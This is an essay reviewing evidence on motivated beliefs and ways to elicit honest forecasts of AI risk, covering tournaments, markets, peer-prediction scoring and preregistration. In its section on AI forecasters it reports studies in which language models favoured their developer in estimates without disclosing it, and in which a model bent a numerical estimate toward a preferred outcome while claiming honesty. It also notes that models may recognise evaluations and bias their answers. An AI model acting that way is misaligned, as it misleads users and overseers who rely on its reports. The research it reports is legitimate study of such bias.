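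People can also accept bad news and later forget it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) gave participants in Bonn, mostly students, a short IQ test and put them in groups of ten. Participants estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of their group. They then learned whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen members, so people with the same rank could get good or bad news.

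Bad news lowered estimates by an average of 14 percentage points among people Zimmermann asked again in the same session, but by only 4 points among those asked again a month later. Good news raised estimates by about 11 points in both groups.

Zimmermann then tried incentives at two points. Just after the feedback, one group learned that in a month they would earn money for judging their rank accurately. Among those who got bad news, estimates were still about 16 points lower a month later. The bonus was at most €2, though they didn't know the amount in advance. Other groups got a surprise offer of money a month after the feedback for remembering it correctly. For €2, 91% of those with good news remembered it correctly, but only 50% of those with bad news did. For €50, the figures were 85% and 77%.

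The early announcement is the best evidence in these experiments that payment can change what people believe, not just what they report. The €50 offer seems to have got people to recall something they still knew but had stopped thinking about. In the €2 group, a quarter of those with bad news said they couldn't recall it, although that answer paid nothing and a guess might have earned the €2. In a separate memory task with nothing unpleasant to remember, only one person in 45 said they couldn't recall. Zimmermann didn't ask the €50 group for a new estimate of their rank, so remembering the news may not have changed what they believed. Both incentive groups also took part in autumn 2017, well over a year after the groups Zimmermann compared them with, and may have differed from them in other ways.

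In a newer laboratory experiment, Maier and Quint (2025) found that self-serving recall and the tendency to remember whatever resembles current information reinforce each other, especially when people make little effort to remember. At an AI company where most of the news is good, staff might find earlier good news easiest to recall. Paying for accurate answers could help by making them try harder to remember. Zimmermann's results suggest that the company should announce the payment before staff forget the bad news.

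### A prize against a shareholding

The partisans in the surveys had no financial stake in the facts. Bullock and colleagues estimate that more than half the gap came from people who valued cheering for their side at less than 17 cents. Their results probably apply best to people who argue about AI out of loyalty to a side, whether they admire the companies or fear them. An employee with shares has a much stronger motive. The most any of these experimenters offered for one correct answer was €50, while Petra, the engineer who believes 4% and writes 1%, has shares worth $3 million.

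If Petra's company paid her $1 million minus $1 million times her Brier score, her expected loss from misreporting would be $1 million times the square of the misstatement. Writing 1% when she believed 4% would cost her 0.03² × $1 million, or $900. If she thought there was even a one-in-3,000 chance that a candid answer would lose her the shares, she would still do better to write 1%. A chief executive's incentives are harder still to outweigh, because their public statements can move the share price. For a founder with $20 billion in shares, a 0.01% fall costs $2 million.

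The prize has a weaker incentive to offset in Petra's private beliefs, because her shares are worth the same whatever she thinks. Engelmann's participants likewise couldn't avoid a shock by misreading a pattern. A low estimate of the risk mainly spares her worry, though it may also spare her the feeling that she ought to resign and give up the shares. A prize far below $3 million might therefore be enough to make her think harder. But the larger bonuses did little for people who couldn't improve their evidence, and Petra can't run the tests her company never paid for.

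All these experimenters could also look up the right answer. Nobody can check whether humanity will go extinct in time to pay people for accuracy, and paying for "don't know" without also paying for correct answers would only encourage people to abstain. If a sponsor instead asked judges to reward the estimate that seems most accurate, people would have a reason to tell the judges what they want to hear. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, studied how people write messages for readers who would like certain things to be true. When Thaler paid the writers for being perceived as truthful, their messages became less truthful. A panel of AI executives would probably reward different estimates than a panel of safety donors.

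Payment is more promising for questions that a company can settle within weeks, such as how often its model will break a rule in the next round of tests. The company could announce the prize before the results arrive, and give staff the logs and time to read them. But even if two employees agreed on all these answers, they could still differ twentyfold on the chance of extinction.

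## Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and questions that never resolve

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets reward many people for accuracy and combine their answers into one probability, without trying to make any one person impartial. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and people who let their wishes guide their answers lose points or money, so their answers count for less over time. But these penalties only apply to questions that resolve, so researchers have looked for other ways to score forecasts of extinction.

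### From many judgments to one probability

Tournament organisers write questions, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. Participants give a probability for each question and can revise it as news arrives. The organisers combine the current answers, often by taking the median. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10%, while the 60% answer raises the average to 21%. Once a question resolves, each participant gets a Brier score, and after many questions the organisers can give more weight to people with better records.

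Such records also identify superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a contest run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The method beat the simple average of forecasts from a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%.

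A single prize for the winner can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Someone who agrees with a consensus of 20% can't come first by reporting 20%, because everyone else will get the same score. Answering 2% gives them a good chance of winning if the event doesn't happen.

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. If it costs 20 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain 10 cents and buys, which pushes the price up. When nobody wants to trade at the current price, observers can read it as the market's probability. If traders all bet with a specific degree of caution, this price equals their average belief weighted by their money. A trader with $9,000 who believes 4% and another with $1,000 who believes 20% would settle on a price of 5.6 cents. Traders who bet badly lose influence only after contracts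 pay out, so until then a wealthy AI founder's opinion can count for far more than a graduate student's.

Prediction markets may be accurate without real money. In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared a real-money market with a play-money one on American football games and found them about equally accurate. They suggested that real money gives people more reason to look for information, but that play-money markets combine it better. Traders can build up play money only by predicting well, so outside wealth gives nobody extra influence.

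In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events through either markets or polls scored for accuracy. Market prices beat the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, and moved the average closer to 0% or 100% to correct for underconfidence. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for forecasting AI risk. However, few participants can have had much at stake in the answers beyond the contest itself.

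### Why a market cannot price extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2050 could never pay anyone, so its price should be close to zero no matter how likely extinction is.

Reversing the contract so that it pays $1 if humanity survives doesn't help. It would pay the same as a government bond that pays $1 on the same date in every future where anyone is alive to spend the money. A trader should therefore pay the same price for either, whether they put the chance of extinction at 30% or zero. An observer who compared the two prices would conclude that traders saw no risk.

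Fear of extinction might instead lower the price of the bond, because people who expect to die have less reason to save. But, as with private loans, a 10% risk within a decade would have only a small effect, and people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save. Two named people can avoid the problem if the optimist pays the pessimist first, but in a market of strangers, traders would have to trust every pessimist to repay.

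Markets can pay out on smaller disasters, but traders have little incentive to correct the price when the possible disaster is years away. Suppose the price implies a 5% chance that an AI accident kills a million people by the end of 2036, and a trader is certain this is too high. She can pay 95 cents for a contract that returns $1 in ten years if no such accident happens. That is a return of about 0.5% a year, so she would do better to put her money in a savings account.

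### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good near-term proxies are hard to find. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit where Karger is research director, tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

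*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. In the last stage, the merged teams saw another team's arguments before giving their final answers. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

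The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument, although they could earn money by persuading others.

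Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for confirmation of their existing views because any embarrassing feedback was so far off. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits motivated reasoning. But someone who sincerely thinks that only much more powerful systems will be dangerous would also give ordinary near-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

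The format may be partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the announcement, doubted that comment threads were suitable for such complex topics. Another often waited more than a week for replies from teammates who were "mostly anonymous usernames". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect who joined each group rather than what the experts have learned about extinction.

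The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. A staff member at the institute thought the format probably affected tournament participants less, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this on them at the time.

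### How the forecasts scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
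| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also far overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was larger. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in general, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology.

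Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant didn't beat a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

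Combining forecasts helps less when everyone errs in the same direction, as forecasters have on AI progress. In a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, professional forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. In his next contest, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress again beat the forecasts, and AI experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did. Neither group has consistently predicted AI progress better than the other.

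The most important result for AI risk is that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on any of the long-run risks. The usual reason to trust a superforecaster's 1% over an expert's 6% is that the superforecaster has been right about other things. If the most accurate quarter of participants had been much more or less worried than the rest, that would have been a reason to shift our own views in the same direction, but accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views.

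Forecasting skill may still carry over to questions about extinction. With only 38 questions, luck in individual scores would hide a weak relationship. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

But more questions of the same kind may not help much. A reader of the announcement quoted the tournament's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both sides give each event a 40% chance, the outcomes can't favour either side, however many events are scored. Scores can help settle the argument only if the two sides make different near-term forecasts.

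### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters for matching other forecasters' answers when there is no outcome to score against. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer well, each person's best strategy is to submit the most accurate answer they can.

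People could also coordinate on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all guess zero, all submit the 100 million they find in a quick search, or all build careful models and arrive at 500 million. Once they settle on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, the three can win only by answering 500 million. This assumes that people who work hard will reach the same answer, but participants in the XPT didn't do so in four months.

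Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast Covid cases, the weather, share prices and other outcomes due at the end of the month. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for the best Brier-style scores, the second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that nobody would score their answers. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those matching the panel and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the people scored on outcomes did somewhat better than those matching the panel, at −0.61 against −0.51.

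For short-run questions, predicting a skilled panel's answers worked about as well as predicting the outcome. But the superforecasters in the study were competing to predict real outcomes. On questions about extinction, neither group could be scored against an outcome, and each would be trying to guess what the other thinks.

Karger and colleagues also asked superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect Covid deaths. The forecasters converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues consider sound in hindsight. However, this convergence is weak evidence of accuracy because the method rewards agreement.

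Their mathematical model shows where the method could go wrong. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize for matching the others, with weight π. Her best answer is

(α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from the others) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects a median of 5%. If the prize and the truth matter equally to her, she should answer 12.5%. If the prize matters nine times as much, she should answer 6.5%, so a larger prize makes her report less honest. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each person's evidence is unbiased, so that nobody expects the others to be wrong in a particular direction. They defend the assumption by noting that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. But the XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and views on extinction, so a good record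 on other subjects is weak support for the assumption here.

The method also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues reply that information rarely stays private in a large group. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. This argument doesn't apply to test results that an AI company has kept secret, and an engineer who had seen them would score better by leaving them out of her forecast.

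In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may also have been better judges of danger, or they may have just assumed that others agreed with them. That assumption could have worked well because more than half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom thought the risks were low.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of people will choose each one. An answer earns

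log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30% of people say "high risk" where respondents predicted 15%, each of them earns log 2, or 0.69. If everyone else says "low risk", they each earn log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose AI researchers know that either 60% or 20% of their profession privately considers the risk high, and initially think the two equally likely. A researcher is three times as likely to consider the risk high if the true figure is 60%, so one who does should raise her probability for that figure to 75%. She then expects half of her colleagues to say "high", while those who consider the risk low expect only a third to say so. She should therefore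 think that the group underestimates how common her view is. If everyone else is honest, her expected score is about 0.11 if she says "high" and −0.19 if she says "low".

Prelec's method works only if respondents start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, expect others to be honest, and are numerous enough that one answer barely changes the share giving each response. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, but these don't show whether people's beliefs were accurate.

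Neither method can detect a bias that the whole group shares. If Petra's colleagues split into two groups and reason impartially from their company's skewed studies, both groups will answer 10% instead of 20% and earn full marks for matching. With the truth serum, if 90% of staff say "low risk" and everyone predicted 90%, the answer earns log 1, or zero. The score would be the same whether the true risk was 1% or 50%. Recruiting people from outside the company would help only if they had different evidence.

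### An expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May, in which both groups gave a median 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms at least nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

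This question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so panellists are predicting their colleagues' future opinions. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035 but that experts will be slow to admit it should give a later date. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already corrected an earlier report on the panel because of an error involving this kind of question.

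Superforecasters on the panel also moved toward the experts. On a scale of technological importance where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. News of rapid progress probably did more to close the gap than four months of argument did in the XPT. But the scale measures AI's importance, not its danger, and 70% of the superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

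The panel may still be underestimating AI progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster owns no shares and has no career to protect. On ordinary questions, AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus compares the median answer of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots on yes-or-no questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 for the summer, effectively a tie.

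The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, saying AI hasn't equalled superforecasters in its client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it also has a stake in the answer.

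The AI systems may owe some of their success to other forecasters. On some ForecastBench questions, participants can see the current price in a prediction market. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well by staying close to the market price, but questions about extinction have no meaningful price to copy.

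However, AI systems can copy people's opinions of the risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

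Kauk warns that the models' judgments are not independent, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then *n* forecasters provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if the correlation were 0.5, 241 models would provide about as much information as two independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between language models' forecasting biases and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. A model that learned from skewed evidence about AI risk would probably repeat the skew. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that using AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular, and that more capable systems may learn to recognise such evaluations and bias their answers.

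AI models' forecasts can also favour the companies that made them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mention an investment they were considering. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

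The preference may depend partly on what a model believes about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models told they were "Kingo", a fictional system, strongly preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it.

Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments looks much like motivated reasoning in people. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the answer would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money only if the answer was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. The experiment didn't test estimates of AI risk, but a model might raise its estimate in the same way if it thought alarming forecasts would make people more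 careful, or lower it if it thought they would cause panic.

AI forecasters do have one advantage over Petra. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, changing only the name of the company, and measure how much the answer changes. They can't ask Petra again as someone who never owned the shares. But this test finds only biases that depend on the detail they change. If the model relies on the same skewed evidence for every version of the question, its answers will agree and still be wrong.

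## Predictions recorded in advance

People who have seen a result can nearly always explain why it was to be expected. Nosek and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call this postdiction and argue that researchers often mistake it for successful prediction, partly because of hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along. Their remedy is preregistration, in which researchers write down their hypothesis, measures and analysis before they see the data, usually on a website that records the date.

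Suppose a company tests a safeguard that does nothing, and measures ten kinds of misbehaviour. If each measure has an independent 5% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that hopes for good news can report that measure and sincerely believe it was the important one all along. If the team had to name one measure beforehand, the chance of a false success would be 5%.

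Preregistration has three levels of strictness. In plain registration, researchers announce a study and roughly what it will measure. In a pre-analysis plan, they also fix the exact outcomes, the statistical model and the rules for discarding data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, so researchers don't need a striking finding to get published.

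### Evidence from medicine, psychology and economics

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to pick the main outcome after seeing the results.

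A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, and that drug companies had supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the public institute that funded the trials had become more directly involved in running them. Twelve of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their teams can't have registered them at the outset, though they may have done so before seeing results.

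*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. The journal's promise to publish probably matters too, because preregistration without that promise has shown much less effect. Among 193 preregistered psychology studies without it, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies that were not preregistered.

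*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 statistical results from 314 economics articles on randomised trials. It looked for a pile-up of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that authors adjusted their analyses until they reached the threshold or that journals rejected results that narrowly missed it. Registration alone made no detectable difference. Of the 83 articles with registered trials, 44 had a detailed plan, and these showed less of a pile-up at the 5% threshold. Authors who volunteer a plan may be more careful anyway, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that compulsory plans might not work as well.

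Two studies of medical research reached different results about registration. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the bias towards sponsors in drug trials, which is the closest of these results to the problem at AI companies. Fang and Humphreys, in unpublished work, found no change in the pattern of borderline results in medical journals after registration rules came in.

### The Protzko retraction

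In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (2023), Protzko, Krosnick and 15 colleagues, including Nosek, reported that new findings replicated well when researchers used rigorous methods such as preregistration. They argued that the high replication rate justified confidence in those methods. The result seemed encouraging and would have been a notable success, since *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found that only about half of 164 earlier papers replicated.

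The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who had served as a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the journal's reasons in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*: the authors had said they preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, but they hadn't, and they had selected measures and analyses after seeing the data. She also looked for the preregistrations that the paper said existed for its pilot studies and found only a handful.

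The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that preregistration works, though it doesn't show that preregistration fails. It also shows that a plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the finished paper. Peer reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication, and the journal accepted the paper anyway. Two outside critics then prompted an investigation that took more than seven months. The critics could make their case partly because the project's files were public, which an AI company's internal test plans usually are not.

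Preregistration also doesn't fix one of the faults in Petra's estimate. It stops her company from choosing which results to report, but the company still decides which tests to run. If it preregistered only the tests it expected to pass and reported every result faithfully, the available studies would still point to 10% instead of 20%.

### Seven predictions from 2021

People rarely record AI forecasts in a registry, but they do publish dated predictions, and some of those dates have now arrived. In 2021, a reader commenting on a transcript of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano asked both camps for concrete predictions limited to "roughly 2026". A commenter who leaned towards Christiano offered seven, and expected to be very disappointed if fewer than five came true.

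The commenter's prediction that between 10% and 70% of American car trips would be autonomous was clearly wrong, as the real share is far below 10%. Another prediction, that humanoid household robots would be on sale "in some form", clearly came true. But a reader who had offered to bet against it backed out after realising that any flashy, useless robot would count if somebody bought one.

Whether other predictions came true depends on who grades them. The commenter predicted that AI would do at least half of the programming that people would have done in 2019. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but nobody measures its share of all such work. The commenter also expected chatbots to pass Turing tests regularly while being only about as competent as GPT-3, a model from 2020. Today's chatbots are far more competent, so a forecaster could be right about the Turing tests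 and still badly underestimate AI.

When pressed for a definite economic prediction, the commenter said that a reputable institution would credit AI with adding at least 0.5% to American or world output. The other reader found a 2019 article that already credited AI with $2 trillion, more than 2% of world output, so the prediction had come true before the commenter made it.

A generous grader could count five of the seven predictions as correct, and a strict one perhaps two. The commenter gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

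### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, contains many more numerical predictions. In it, AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the forecast of 85%.

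The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. The reason is sensible, and the choice was hardly self-serving, since it makes their scenario look worse. But a reader can't tell whether they would have averaged by category if the results had been different. On the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the graph they first published contained an error and didn't match their model.

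The baseline can also change. The group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026), this arguably makes the scenario's grade unfairly harsh.

They judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace, but conceded that one, about how companies train their models, was already true when they wrote it. They had also predicted that there would be no more chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". They did not decide whether this prediction had failed, because a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users provoke, and users had partly provoked Grok's.

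An outside grader is not necessarily stricter than forecasters grading themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, "late by weeks, not months". But the scenario was only four months old in August, so a month's delay means progress took about 25% longer than predicted. The grader also initially used a newer version of the benchmark that the scenario named.

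### A sceptic's predictions

Gary Marcus publishes a list of predictions most years and grades it himself. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged his seven main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced that December. A critic scored the same predictions 3.25 out of seven. Marcus had predicted "no massive advance", and added in brackets that there would be no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. GPT-5 did not appear in 2024, but the critic marked the prediction false because reasoning models seemed a massive advance. Marcus replied that GPT-5 had been his explicit criterion, and accused the critic of motivated reasoning. He was right by that criterion, but his wording could also be read as naming GPT-5 as only one example of a massive advance.

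Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence, and later counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence ones as correct. If "high confidence" means 90%, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about 15. However, many of these predictions were that existing trends would continue, such as that copyright lawsuits would go on, power consumption would rise, and language models would still make things up. He deserves more credit for rejecting Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. One of his medium-confidence predictions was that 2025 "could well be" the year when AI companies' valuations start to fall. No outcome could prove that wrong, including the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $300 billion to $500 billion that year.

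Marcus also predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would be endlessly hyped but unreliable outside narrow uses. He seems to have been right. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. But *AI 2027* also predicted agents that were impressive in theory and unreliable in practice, and its authors judged their prediction correct too, so the result doesn't favour either side.

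### Making a prediction gradable

A stranger can grade a prediction if it has a date, a measure, a source for that measure, a judge and a probability. The 2021 forecast about self-driving cars had a measure, the share of trips, but the reader who wanted to bet on it knew of no source for that figure. The commenter could have chosen a figure that a regulator already publishes, set a deadline of 31 December 2026, named a judge with no stake in the answer, and given a probability, such as 30%. If the event did not happen by the deadline, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.09.

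Careful wording won't prevent every dispute over whether a prediction came true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author first thought the prediction had failed, but on review found the case ambiguous. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It handles ambiguous cases well by stating what evidence would reverse each verdict.

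Forecasters should also commit to grading every prediction they make. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", and *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years. This is impressive, but the praise comes from a collaborator, and few people would have returned to the scenario if it had done badly. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades all its forecasts in public. Of 69 since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The forecasters grade their own work, but since they admit to 23 misses, they are probably not grading very generously.

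### Whether the record changes beliefs

No study appears to have tested whether people who record predictions about AI later hold more accurate beliefs than people who don't. There are only individual cases, and the best is the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the climb moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They could calculate this only because they had written down numbers. Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025.

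But a revised belief isn't necessarily more accurate. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that a January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks AI could handle already looked clearly too low by early March. If progress sped up in 2026, moving the predicted dates later after a slow 2025 may have been a mistake. A wider survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, doesn't clearly show which way to correct forecasts either. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, its respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

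Marcus has changed his mind less in response to his record. He admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors", who gave OpenAI far more money than he expected. But he marked 16 of 17 predictions correct, which gave him little reason to reconsider, and he began his list for 2026 by again predicting that human-level AI would not arrive.

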